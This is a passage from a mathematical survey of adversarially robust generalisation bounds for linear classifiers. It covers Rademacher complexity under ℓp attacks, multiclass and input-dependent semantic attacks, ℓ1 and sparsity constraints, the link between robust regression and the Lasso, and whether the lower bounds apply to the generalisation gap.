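The exponent is zero exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, or equivalently p ≤ r′. A vector's ℓp norm never increases as p grows, so for p ≤ r′ a limit on ‖w‖_p also limits ‖w‖_r′, which determines how much margin the attacker can remove. For p > r′, many small weights can satisfy the limit on ‖w‖_p and still add up to a large ‖w‖_r′. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the learner should penalise an ℓp norm with p between 1 and r′. Under an ℓ2 attack, p = 1 and p = 2 both satisfy this rule, so it can't be used to choose between them.

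Attacks with the same ε in different norms are not equally strong. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 on 784 pixels can change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 attack needs a radius of 2.8 to include all of these changes, and for p = 2 its added term then equals that of the ℓ∞ attack. The zero in the ℓ2 row therefore means no growth with d only if the ℓ2 radius stays fixed as d grows.

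When p = r′, one can also compute the adversarial complexity exactly. As before, let u = Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = εΣσᵢ. For fixed signs, the learner maximises ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖_p over ‖w‖_p ≤ W. Vectors of norm s achieve at most s(‖u‖_q − v), so the maximum is W(‖u‖_q − v) if this is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaging over σ and −σ, with t = |v|, gives W‖u‖_q when t ≤ ‖u‖_q and W(‖u‖_q + t)/2 otherwise. The attack therefore raises the complexity only through sign patterns for which ε|Σσᵢ| exceeds ‖Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ‖_q.

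Such patterns can be extremely rare. Suppose that p = r = 2 and that the inputs are perpendicular and all have length R = 8.4. Then ‖u‖₂ = R√n, and an attack with ε = 1 has an effect only if |Σσᵢ| > 8.4√n. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of random signs is far from zero, this has a probability below 10⁻¹⁴. The upper bound allows an increase of about 5%, but the actual increase is practically zero.

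### A sharper bound for the standard complexity

The upper bound on Rad_adv includes Rad_std, and a loose estimate of Rad_std can make the attack term look less important than it is. Let X be the matrix with one column for each training input and one row for each coordinate. For 1 < p ≤ 2, the older estimate is

Rad_std ≤ (W/n) · √(q−1) · ‖X‖_{q,2},

where ‖X‖_{q,2} combines the ℓq norms of the n examples by an ℓ2 norm. In the bound of Awasthi and colleagues from the previous section, the matrix norm is ‖Xᵀ‖_{2,q}, which combines the coordinates' ℓ2 norms instead.

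Their proof starts from Rad_std = (W/n)E‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖_q. By Jensen's inequality, the expected norm is at most the q-th root of its expected q-th power, and that expected power is a sum with one term per coordinate. Khintchine's inequality then bounds each term by a constant times the q-th power of the ℓ2 norm of that coordinate's values across the examples. The older proof adds the examples one at a time and uses only the ℓq norm of each, so it loses information about which coordinates the examples share.

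The new bound improves both the constant and the matrix norm, and coincides with the older bound at p = 2. The constant falls from 1.73 to 1.32 at q = 4, and from 3 to 1.98 at q = 10. The older norm can be up to min(n,d)^(1/2−1/q) times as large as the new one. The two norms are equal if all entries of X have the same absolute value, and differ most if each example has a single non-zero coordinate that no other example uses, as in the identity matrix.

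The gap between the new and older bounds can change how the attack term compares with the standard complexity. For example, when the data matrix is the identity, with n = d = 784, p = 4/3, q = 4 and W = 1, every signed sum of the inputs has 784 entries of ±1, so Rad_std is exactly 784^(1/4)/784 ≈ 0.0067. The new bound gives 0.0089 and the older one 0.062. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 adds a term of about 0.0075, which is larger than the true standard complexity but only about an eighth of the older bound.

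For p > 2, and so q < 2, the bound with ‖Xᵀ‖_{2,q} holds with constant 1, while the bound with the older norm needs a constant that grows with d. For example, when p = ∞ and X is the identity matrix, ‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖₁ is always d, but ‖X‖_{1,2} is √d.

### Khim and Loh's upper bound

Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, derived the upper bound at about the same time as Yin and colleagues, using a method that also covers any ℓr attack. They replace a classifier f with a transformed function Ψf, whose value at (x, y) is the lowest score f(x′) the attacker can reach if y = +1 and the highest if y = −1. As with the robust margin, the worst-case loss of f is then the ordinary loss of Ψf, so the ordinary generalisation bound applies.

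For a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨w,x⟩ + b, the transformed function is ⟨w,x⟩ + b − yε‖w‖_r′. Khim and Loh set separate limits M₂ on ‖w‖₂ and M on ‖w‖_r′, assume that ‖xᵢ‖₂ ≤ R, and bound the complexity by

M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n).

The dimension does not appear because M limits the relevant norm directly. If the learner limits only ‖w‖₂ and the attack is ℓ∞, M can be as large as M₂√d, which brings back the dimension factor. The second term then equals the one in the bound of Awasthi and colleagues for p = 2, including the factor 1/2. The bound in terms of M has no term for the intercept b, so it holds as stated only if all classifiers in the class share the same b. Letting b vary between −B and B adds up to B/√n.

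The two 2018 papers drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar upper bounds. Khim and Loh write that attacks have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error, because the added term shrinks as 1/√n. They treat M as a constant, whereas Yin and colleagues fix ‖w‖_p and let d grow. Khim and Loh give no lower bound, so their result leaves open whether the attack raises the complexity at all. The symmetry argument gives a lower bound for their class too, provided that b is fixed at zero. It needs only a class that contains the zero vector, and −w whenever it contains w. The complexity is then at least Rad_std and at least ε · max‖w‖_r′ · E|Σσᵢ|/(2n), where the maximum is over the class.

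### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class and predicts the class with the largest score ⟨w_k,x⟩. The margin is the score of the true class y minus the largest other score. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce the lead of y over a rival class k by ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁, so the robust margin is the smallest value over k ≠ y of

⟨w_y − w_k, x⟩ − ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁.

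The deduction is no longer the same for every example, because it depends on the true class and on the rival class that comes closest after the attack.

Yin and colleagues assume that ‖w_k‖_p ≤ W for every class and bound the robust error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the share of training examples with robust margin at most γ by no more than

(2WK/γ) · [ε√K d^(1/q)/√n + (1/n) Σ_k E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ over examples of class k‖_q] + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

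The attack term has the same dimension factor as in the two-class case and grows as K^1.5. The bound without an attack grows only as K, apart from any effect of K on the data.

For ten classes of 28 × 28 images with p = 2, W = γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000, the attack term is 0.72. With n = 1,000 it is 5.6, which makes the bound uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Unlike the two-class result, this is only an upper bound. Yin and colleagues claim the dependence on d "at least for the generalization upper bound that we obtain", so a different proof might give a smaller term.

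The January 2019 version of Khim and Loh's paper has a K-class bound whose attack term is (4K/γ)·εM/√n, where M is now an upper bound on ‖w_k‖_r′ for every class k. This term equals 0.46 in the 60,000-example case. It grows as K, whereas the term of Yin and colleagues grows as K^1.5 and is smaller for fewer than four classes.

Khim and Loh's bound depends better on K, but its training error can be larger. They let the attacker choose a separate input change for each class score, which under an ℓ∞ attack lowers the true class's score by ε‖w_y‖₁ and raises each rival's by ε‖w_k‖₁, even though a single change may not do all of this. Their bound therefore deducts ε(‖w_y‖₁ + ‖w_k‖₁) from the margin against class k, which is never smaller than the true deduction ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁ and can be much larger. For example, adding the same large vector to every weight vector changes no prediction and no true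 robust margin, but it increases the deduction in their bound.

They suggest that covering numbers, which count how many functions are needed to approximate every function in a class, might remove the factor K. With the tools they had, this would have added terms that depend on network depth.

The complexity of the K-class robust margins does grow to some extent with both d and K. Consider a sample of n zero inputs, divided equally among the K classes, and let S_k be the sum of the random signs in class k. The robust margin for class k is then minus a deduction, which is ε times the largest distance ‖w_k − w_j‖₁ to another class. This distance is between 0 and 2Wd^(1/q). Matching the signs requires a large deduction in classes with negative S_k and a small one elsewhere. Since |S_k| averages about 0.8√(n/K), the complexity would be at most about 2√K·T even if the deductions could be chosen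 freely within these limits, where T ≈ 0.4εWd^(1/q)/√n is the two-class attack term.

The learner can reach at least half of this when K is large. Let v have d equal entries and ‖v‖_p = W. The learner assigns v or −v to the classes with negative S_k, using both v and −v at least once, and the zero vector to all other classes. The deduction is then 2εWd^(1/q) for the classes with negative S_k and half as much for the others, which gives a complexity of about √K·T. For this sample, the complexity grows with K as √K and with d as d^(1/q). Combining this complexity estimate with the contraction inequality would give an attack term less than 1/K times the one in the bound of Yin and colleagues.

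### Attacks whose strength depends on the input

In the two-class results above, the attacker can make the same changes to every input, but in some attacks the available changes depend on the input. For example, an attacker may reword a sentence to fool a text classifier without changing the sentence's meaning, and some sentences are easier to exploit than others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse classifiers in which a network turns a text x into a vector z(x) and a linear classifier labels this vector. A second network measures the change in meaning, and the attacker may move that network's output by at most η.

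Near a given text, they approximate both networks by linear maps. A small rewording u moves z(x) by Ju and moves the output of the second network by √(uᵀBu), where the matrices J and B depend on x. Maximising ⟨w,Ju⟩ subject to uᵀBu ≤ η² gives η√(wᵀS(x)w), with S(x) = JB⁻¹Jᵀ. The robust margin is then

y(⟨w,z(x)⟩ + b) − η√(wᵀS(x)w).

If S(x) were the identity matrix for every x, the deduction would be η‖w‖₂, as in an ordinary ℓ2 attack, and it would multiply the single number Σσᵢ in the Rademacher complexity. When S(x) varies, the deduction instead contributes Σσᵢ√(wᵀS(xᵢ)w). The attack then helps the class fit random signs, because the learner can choose a w whose deduction is large on examples with sign −1 and small on the others.

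An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Let every z(xᵢ) be zero and b = 0, and let there be one coordinate for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the n examples. Let S(xᵢ) be diagonal, with a 1 for every subset that contains example i and a 0 for the others. For any sign pattern, the learner can put all the weight W on the coordinate for the subset of examples with sign −1. The deduction is then ηW on those examples and 0 on the rest. The complexity is therefore ηW/2 however large n is. With S(x) equal to the identity, it would be about 0.4ηW/√n, even though the largest eigenvalue of S(xᵢ), which measures the attack's strength in its strongest direction, is 1 in both cases.

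Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore use the trace of S(x), the sum of its eigenvalues. They prove that the attack adds at most a constant times ηW√(τ/n) to the complexity bound, where τ is the average trace over the training texts and ‖w‖₂ ≤ W. If every S(x) has rank at most k and largest eigenvalue at most Λ, then τ is at most kΛ, whatever the dimension of z(x). They give no matching lower bound, and their upper bound can be loose. For example, when S(x) is always the identity, τ equals the dimension, so the added term grows as the square root of the dimension, but the exact result for ℓ2 attacks with p = 2 has no such factor.

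They also measured S(x) for FinBERT, a network that classifies the sentiment of financial text, on 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. In the median sentence, the largest eigenvalue of S(x) was about 110 times wᵀS(x)w for the weights FinBERT uses. When they estimated the matrices from generated paraphrases of 185 sentences, the ratio was about 30. The deduction depends on the square root of these quantities, so a bound based on the largest eigenvalue would overstate the lost margin by a factor of roughly 5 to 11.

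At the largest budget, the linear approximation also classed about 97% of the sentences as attackable, but the available paraphrases, at most 40 per sentence, changed the classifier's prediction for about 39%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari attribute the difference to the small number of paraphrases and to errors in the approximation. These measurements concern one classifier with fixed weights, so they do not test the Rademacher bound, which covers every w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W.

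## When ℓ1 constraints or sparsity remove the dimension factor

The attack term depends on the class of classifiers only through the largest ℓ1 norm among its weight vectors, which is W d^(1/q) for the class ‖w‖_p ≤ W. A learner can avoid the factor d^(1/q) by limiting either the ℓ1 norm or the number of nonzero weights, so that the largest ℓ1 norm does not grow with d. Whether this helps depends on the data, because the smaller class may contain no classifier that fits it.

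### The largest ℓ1 norm in the class

Take any closed and bounded set of weight vectors that contains the zero vector, and contains −w whenever it contains w. Let A be the largest ℓ1 norm in the set. Then for every sample,

max{Rad_std, T} ≤ Rad_adv ≤ Rad_std + T, with T = εA · E|Σσᵢ| / (2n).

Since E|Σσᵢ| lies between √(n/2) and √n, T lies between εA/(2√(2n)) and εA/(2√n).

The proof starts from the earlier expression for the adversarial complexity, which is 1/n times the expected maximum of ⟨w,u⟩ − v‖w‖₁ over w in the weight set, where u = Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = εΣσᵢ. The upper bound follows from the argument Awasthi and colleagues use for the ℓp ball. This argument requires only that the weight set contain the zero vector.

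For the lower bound, we pair each sign pattern σ with −σ and write t for |v|. Because the set is symmetric, the two patterns give the maxima of ⟨w,u⟩ − t‖w‖₁ and ⟨w,u⟩ + t‖w‖₁ over w in the set. Evaluating both expressions at the same w shows that the maxima sum to at least 2⟨w,u⟩ for every w in the set, so Rad_adv ≥ Rad_std. The first maximum is also at least 0, because the set contains the zero vector. The second is at least tA, because either the vector with the largest ℓ1 norm or its negative has ⟨w,u⟩ ≥ 0. Their average is at least tA/2, so Rad_adv ≥ T.

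For fixed ε and n, the attack term therefore grows with d exactly when A does. The set does not have to be convex, and the exponent p affects the term only through A.

If every vector in a symmetric set has ℓ1 norm exactly A, the attack subtracts the same εA from every margin of every classifier. Subtracting a constant does not help the class fit random signs, so Rad_adv equals Rad_std. If the smallest ℓ1 norm in the set is a, the same proof works with A − a in place of A, which gives no improvement when the set contains the zero vector. Rescaling a nonzero weight vector by a positive factor changes none of its predictions, so every linear classifier can be described by a vector of ℓ1 norm A. Under this description, the attack lowers the training margins by εA but does not change the complexity. Fixing the ℓ2 norm does not have this effect, because vectors with ‖w‖₂ = 1 have ℓ1 norms from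 1 to √d.

### Three weight sets

A is W for the ℓ1 ball ‖w‖₁ ≤ W and W d^(1/q) for the ℓp ball. If the vectors in the ℓp ball are also s-sparse, meaning they have at most s nonzero entries, s replaces d and A = W s^(1/q). With an ℓ2 constraint and s = 16, A is 4W at any image resolution.

The standard complexity still depends on d, but only logarithmically. For the ℓ1 ball, the earlier bound was W r∞ √(2 ln(2d)/n), where r∞ is the largest absolute value in the data. Awasthi and colleagues show that the bound also holds with r∞ replaced by b, the largest root mean square of any coordinate over the training inputs.

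For s-sparse vectors with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the best weight vector uses the s coordinates where |uⱼ| is largest, and Rad_std is W/n times the expected ℓ2 norm of those s entries. Write M for the sum of their squares. Because the exponential function is convex, e^(λM/s) is at most the average of e^(λuⱼ²) over the s chosen coordinates, and so at most 1/s times the sum over all d coordinates. A signed sum uⱼ has E[e^(λuⱼ²)] ≤ 1/√(1 − 2λnb²), the value for a Gaussian variable with variance nb². Choosing λ = 0.45/(nb²) makes this less than 3.2. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (s/λ) ln(3.2d/s), and since E[√M] ≤ √E[M],

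Rad_std ≤ 1.5 W b √(s ln(3.2d/s)/n).

The logarithm appears because the learner can choose which s coordinates to use after seeing the data. If the coordinates were fixed in advance, the bound would be Wb√(s/n).

The table compares the three sets for W = 1, ε = 0.1, n = 1,000 and a root mean square of 0.3 for every pixel at both resolutions.

| Weight set | T, 28 × 28 | T, 56 × 56 | Bound on Rad_std, 28 × 28 | Bound on Rad_std, 56 × 56 |
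|---|---|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, at most 16 nonzero weights | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

In this example sparsity reduces the standard complexity by more than it reduces the attack term, because the pixels are larger than the attack. A limit on the number of nonzero weights is also difficult to impose in training, because there are about 10³³ ways to choose 16 of 784 coordinates. Minimising a convex loss under an ℓ1 constraint, by contrast, is a convex problem.

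### Dense and sparse targets

Yin and colleagues suggest that ℓ1 constraints "might be a potential way" to improve robust generalisation, and the rule of Awasthi and colleagues also gives p = 1 for an ℓ∞ attack. Both recommendations compare classes with the same norm bound W. Suppose the classifier that fits the data has 784 equal weights of 1/28. Its ℓ2 norm is 1, but an ℓ1 ball needs W = 28 = √d to contain it. The attack term is then as large as for ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, and the standard term is larger.

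Two artificial data sets show how much this matters. Each has 10,000 training examples with 784 coordinates equal to ±0.3, and the attack on both has ε = 0.1.

In the dense case, each coordinate independently matches the label's sign with probability 0.8. The equal-weight vector above has an average margin of 5.04. The attack reduces this by 2.8 to 2.24, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so attacks almost never succeed. A classifier that puts equal weights on only 16 of the coordinates fails under attack on about 8% of inputs.

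In the sparse case, 16 coordinates each have the label's sign with probability 0.95, and the other 768 are random. The vector w with 1/4 on each of those 16 coordinates and 0 elsewhere has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 4. The attack reduces its average margin from 1.08 to 0.68.

The next table gives the complexity term in the bound on the robust error rate, 2·Rad_adv/γ, with an upper bound in place of Rad_adv. The ramp width γ is 1.5 for the dense target and 0.5 for the sparse one, which keeps each target's average ramp loss below 0.02.

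| Class that contains the target | Dense target | Sparse target |
|---|---|---|
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| ‖w‖₁ ≤ 28 (dense) or 4 (sparse) | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, at most 16 nonzero weights | does not contain it | 0.17 |

An ℓ1 constraint nearly halves the bound for the sparse target and more than triples it for the dense one. Scaling the dense vector down to fit a smaller ℓ1 ball would not help, because its margins, and therefore γ, would shrink in the same proportion. The attack accounts for little of either difference. Without it, the sparse target's bound would still be 0.34 for the ℓ2 ball and 0.18 for the ℓ1 ball.

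Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) make this objection in general form in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. The limit W may depend on p and d, so removing d^(1/q) from the formula does not determine which norm to constrain. They assume that some target vector labels every input correctly even under attack, and they compare an ℓ1 limit with an ℓ2 limit, each just large enough to include the target. Here, a dense vector has about d entries of ordinary size, and a k-sparse vector has k. Up to constants and the common factor 1/√n, their bounds for an ℓ∞ attack are as follows.

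| Target | Inputs | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| k-sparse | dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | k-sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| k-sparse | k-sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When the target and the inputs are both sparse, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits give similar bounds without an attack, but the ℓ2 bound becomes much worse as ε grows. For k = 16 and d = 784, the attack term is 112ε with the ℓ2 limit and 16ε with the ℓ1 limit. If the target is sparse and the inputs are dense, the ℓ1 limit is already better at ε = 0. If the target is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 limit is better even under an ℓ∞ attack.

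That last result follows partly from the assumption about the target. With k-sparse inputs, the target's margin is at most of order k, while the attack reduces it by an amount of order εd. The target can withstand the attack only if ε is at most of order k/d, and then the attack term εd is at most of order k, less than the standard term √(kd). So the advantage of the ℓ2 limit comes from the standard complexity.

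The table is more reliable for comparing its two columns than as a guarantee for either. Scaling down the target leaves its labels unchanged but shrinks both entries in its row, so the bounds have a definite meaning only once we fix the target's robust margin, for example at 1. The comparison within a row still holds because both entries shrink together.

### The ℓ1 penalty inside robust training

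Robust training already charges for a large ℓ1 norm, since the loss on each example is φ(y⟨w,x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁). The charge is easiest to see with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for a margin m, which support vector machines use. Under an ℓ∞ attack the loss on example i becomes

max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ + ε‖w‖₁).

Khim and Loh bound the average of these losses by the average hinge loss without an attack plus ε‖w‖₁ times the share of examples whose robust margin is below 1. The attack thus works like an ℓ1 penalty whose weight depends on how well the classifier currently does. With ε = 0.1 and 5% of the examples below the threshold, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the penalty by 0.005 times that increase. The penalty is zero when every robust margin is at least 1.

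A penalty λ‖w‖₁ added to the loss has no such threshold. Khim and Loh note that a full penalty of ε‖w‖₁ arises in Wasserstein distributionally robust classification, where the adversary may move the whole training distribution by a limited average distance. They regard this penalty as conservative when a good robust classifier exists, because it applies even to examples the attack cannot affect.

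Yin and colleagues trained on the robust loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all weights, so their objective includes both the attack's penalty and an explicit one. On MNIST, the robust generalisation gap fell as λ rose. With several classes, the explicit term penalises each class's weight vector separately, whereas the attack penalises only the differences between these vectors.

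When the training data allow a positive robust margin on every example, the robust loss alone puts no limit on the size of w. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), multiplying such a w by a larger number always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without end and only their direction settles. Tsilivis and colleagues show that this direction depends on the algorithm. They analyse steepest descent, which at each step makes the best small move as measured by a chosen norm. Gradient descent is the ℓ2 version, and the ℓ1 version, coordinate descent, changes the single weight with the largest gradient. In the limit of very small steps, steepest descent in the ℓp norm approaches the direction that solves

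minimise ‖w‖_p subject to yᵢ⟨w,xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every i.

Equivalently, it minimises ‖w‖_p + λ‖w‖₁ subject to ordinary margins of at least 1, for some λ that increases with ε. Gradient descent on the robust loss therefore minimises a mixture of the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms.

An extreme data set illustrates this mixture. Suppose yx is the same vector z for every training example, with one entry of 1 and 783 entries of 0.15. The ℓ2 solution points in the direction (z − ε)₊, by the soft-thresholding argument used for the exact formula. Without an attack, its ℓ1 norm is 27.5 times its ℓ2 norm. The ratio falls to 24 at ε = 0.1, 9.6 at ε = 0.14, and 1 from ε = 0.15 onwards, where the attack can erase all the weak coordinates. Coordinate descent would use only the strong coordinate at every ε below 1. Robust training with gradient descent thus discards features whose signal is weaker than the attack,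 but it can keep hundreds that are only slightly stronger, so the solution can remain dense.

As ε approaches the largest value at which the data still allow a positive robust margin, all versions of steepest descent approach the same solution, so the choice of algorithm no longer matters. The way the classifier is written can matter as much as the algorithm. If each weight is written as wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ² and gradient descent adjusts aⱼ and bⱼ, then minimising the sum of their squares is the same as minimising ‖w‖₁, because aⱼ² + bⱼ² ≥ |wⱼ|, with equality when aⱼ or bⱼ is zero. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that if the loss falls to zero, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for this problem. They expect this point to be the global minimum but do not prove it.

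### Robust regression and the Lasso

Statisticians knew of a connection between robustness and ℓ1 penalties before the work on adversarial examples. The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, fits a linear regression by minimising the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₁, a penalty that tends to set many weights exactly to zero. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that protecting ordinary regression against errors in the data gives the same kind of solution.

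Let e be the vector of the n residuals eᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨w,xᵢ⟩, where the yᵢ are now real numbers. An adversary may change the n values of each feature j by a vector δⱼ with ‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ c. The residuals become e − Σwⱼδⱼ, and by the triangle inequality their ℓ2 norm is at most ‖e‖₂ + c‖w‖₁. The adversary can reach this limit by making every δⱼ a multiple of e with length c and the sign opposite to wⱼ, since all the changes then push the residuals in the same direction. Hence

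largest ‖e − Σwⱼδⱼ‖₂ = ‖e‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

The norm of the residuals is not squared here. Minimising it with an ℓ1 penalty gives the same solutions as the Lasso after a suitable change of λ. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem in its treatment of the Lasso.

The penalty depends on what the adversary may do. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, the limit applies to each feature separately, so an extra feature always gives the adversary extra room. If a single limit instead applies to the sum of the squares of all the changes, the penalty becomes c‖w‖₂, which does not tend to produce zero weights. In Xu and colleagues' interpretation, the Lasso gives a feature a nonzero weight, roughly speaking, if the feature remains relevant under every change the adversary could make. They also prove that an algorithm that encourages sparsity cannot be stable,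 meaning that replacing one training example may change the result substantially.

An ℓ∞ attack differs from this set of changes because it limits each entry of the data. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the exact training loss. The worst attack on an example with residual eᵢ increases |eᵢ| by ε‖w‖₁, so robust regression minimises the mean of (|eᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)². Expanding the square gives

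mean of eᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (mean of |eᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖₁².

The middle term is a Lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε times the mean absolute residual. In the Lasso, λ is fixed, and choosing it with a theoretical guarantee requires knowing the noise level. Here the weight of the penalty changes with the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to show that the best ε for their error bounds doesn't depend on the noise level.

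The ℓ∞ attacker is weaker than the adversary of Xu and colleagues with c = ε√n. Changing each of a feature's n values by at most ε changes the feature by at most ε√n in ℓ2 norm, so their adversary can make every change the ℓ∞ attacker can. In the worst case, both raise the norm of the residuals by the same amount when all residuals have the same size. With two residuals, 0 and 1, and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1, the ℓ∞ attacker can raise the norm from 1 to 1.105, while the other adversary can raise it to 1.141 by changing only the example with the larger error.

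In practice, robust regression and the Lasso can give very similar solutions. Ribeiro and colleagues varied ε in robust regression and λ in the Lasso on a data set with ten measurements for each of 442 diabetes patients, and the coefficients followed almost the same paths. Both methods also set every weight to zero when ε or λ is large enough. In robust regression this happens once ε reaches maxⱼ |Σᵢ yᵢxᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ |yᵢ|, where j ranges over the features.

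Robust regression and the Lasso differ when ε and λ are small. Suppose there are more features than examples and the examples are linearly independent, so many weight vectors fit the data exactly. For every ε up to some positive threshold, robust regression under an ℓ∞ attack selects an exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The Lasso with a positive λ does not fit the data exactly, because shrinking the weights slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the squared error. In robust regression the increase in error is not negligible, because the loss depends on |eᵢ|, which has a corner at zero.

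This exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is the one that matches an ℓ∞ attack. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the attack raises the fit's root-mean-square error on new data by at most the robust training error at the threshold, multiplied by the ratio of the test-time ε to the threshold. For the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm under the same ℓ∞ attack, their bound on the increase grows as √d.

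## Whether the lower bound applies to the generalisation gap

The lower bound T = εW d^(1/q)·E|Σσᵢ|/(2n) is on the complexity of the class of robust margins (the margin class), while the bound on the generalisation gap uses the complexity of the loss class. The lowest robust error a learner can reach with n examples is a third quantity, distinct from both complexities.

The complexity of the margin class can grow with d even when the generalisation gap is zero. Suppose that no coordinate of any input exceeds ε in absolute value, so that the attacker can replace every input with the zero vector. The complexity of the margin class is still at least T, which grows with d when p > 1. But every robust margin is at most 0 and every ramp loss is 1, so the loss class contains a single function and has complexity zero. The generalisation gap is also zero, because every classifier fails on all training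 examples and all new ones.

Something similar happened with a real network, a VGG-19 that Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained on unaltered photographs and then attacked. Its robust error was 100% on both the training and the test images, so its robust generalisation gap was zero. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the general point that a bound that holds for a whole class can rule out overfitting, where the error is much higher on new data than on the training data, but not underfitting, where the training error is already high.

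### The claim and its caveat

Yin and colleagues present their theorem as "theoretical evidence for the empirical observation that adversarially robust generalization can be hard". They add that the lower bound concerns Rademacher complexity, not generalisation itself. To connect the two, they cite Vladimir Koltchinskii's result that the largest gap between population and training risk in a class is, up to constants, at least the Rademacher complexity of the loss class. They conclude that Rademacher complexity can tightly bound the generalisation error in many settings.

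That argument is about the loss class, but the theorem is about the margin class. The contraction inequality cannot connect them because it gives only an upper bound on the complexity of the loss class. The same mismatch occurs in their theorem for neural networks, which gives a lower bound proportional to ε√(d/n). They introduce it as a bound for the adversarial loss class, but the class they define consists of robust margins.

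### The attack cancels in the average margin

For a fixed w, the attack lowers the margin of every example by the same ε‖w‖₁. It therefore lowers the average margin on the training sample and the average margin on the population by the same amount, and the difference between the two is

⟨w, E[yx] − (1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ⟩,

with or without an attack. By the sharp form of Hölder's inequality, the largest value over the class ‖w‖_p ≤ W is W times the ℓq norm of E[yx] − (1/n)Σyᵢxᵢ. Neither ε nor the factor d^(1/q) appears. For p = 2 and inputs of length at most r, the expected value is at most Wr/√n.

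Adding a constant to a function changes its Rademacher average but not its generalisation gap. The gap compares the function's sample mean with its population mean, so the constant cancels. In the Rademacher average, a constant c is multiplied by Σσᵢ/n, which is rarely zero because random signs rarely balance exactly. The constant therefore contributes about 0.8c/√n in absolute value on average. The supremum over the class can adapt ‖w‖₁ to the signs, which produces the term T.

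The class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1 has a Rademacher complexity of about 0.4/√n, but its generalisation gap is always zero because a constant has the same mean on every sample. Any inequality that bounds the gap from below by the complexity therefore has to exclude such cases.

### Why the functions must be centred

The proof of the generalisation bound replaces the gap with random signs, a step called symmetrisation. The lower bound reverses this step, and the reversal, called desymmetrisation, works for centred functions, from which one has subtracted the population mean. In full,

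E sup |population mean of f − sample mean of f| ≥ ½ E sup |(1/n) Σσᵢ(f(zᵢ) − E f)|,

where both suprema run over the class and the expectations also average over samples.

To prove it, we draw an imaginary second sample z′ᵢ from the same distribution. The centred value f(zᵢ) − E f is the average of f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ) over the imaginary example. Averaging before taking the supremum cannot make the result larger, so replacing the centred value with f(zᵢ) − f(z′ᵢ) does not decrease the right-hand side. The random signs now have no effect, by the same swapping argument as in the proof of the generalisation bound. What remains is half the largest difference between two sample means, and each sample mean differs from the population mean by at most the largest gap on its own sample. The first step fails if E f is not subtracted.

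One can still use the ordinary complexity after subtracting a correction for the means. This correction is at most E|Σσᵢ|/(2n) times the largest |E f| in the class, so it is at most 1/(2√n) for losses between 0 and 1. Yin and colleagues' statement about loss classes is therefore right up to a term of that size.

For robust margins, the correction removes everything the attack added. The largest |E f| is at least εW d^(1/q), because for the w with the largest ℓ1 norm, either w or −w has E[y⟨w,x⟩] ≤ 0. The correction is therefore at least T. With absolute values, as in the inequality above, the complexity of the margin class is at most Rad_std + 2T. Subtracting the correction from half of this leaves at most Rad_std/2, so desymmetrisation never gives a lower bound above Rad_std/2, averaged over samples, however large d is.

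This objection depends on the deduction being the same for every example, which is not true with more than two classes. In the sample of zero inputs with K equally likely classes, the robust margin in class k is minus a deduction of up to 2εW d^(1/q). A learner can give the full deduction of 2εW d^(1/q) to the classes that the sample happens to over-represent and half as much to the others. For large K, the average margin is then lower on the sample than on the population by about 0.4εW d^(1/q)·√(K/n), or √K·T. The dimension factor therefore does appear in the generalisation gap for average margins with many classes, although the ramp loss of every classifier on this sample is still 1.

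### Average margins and errors

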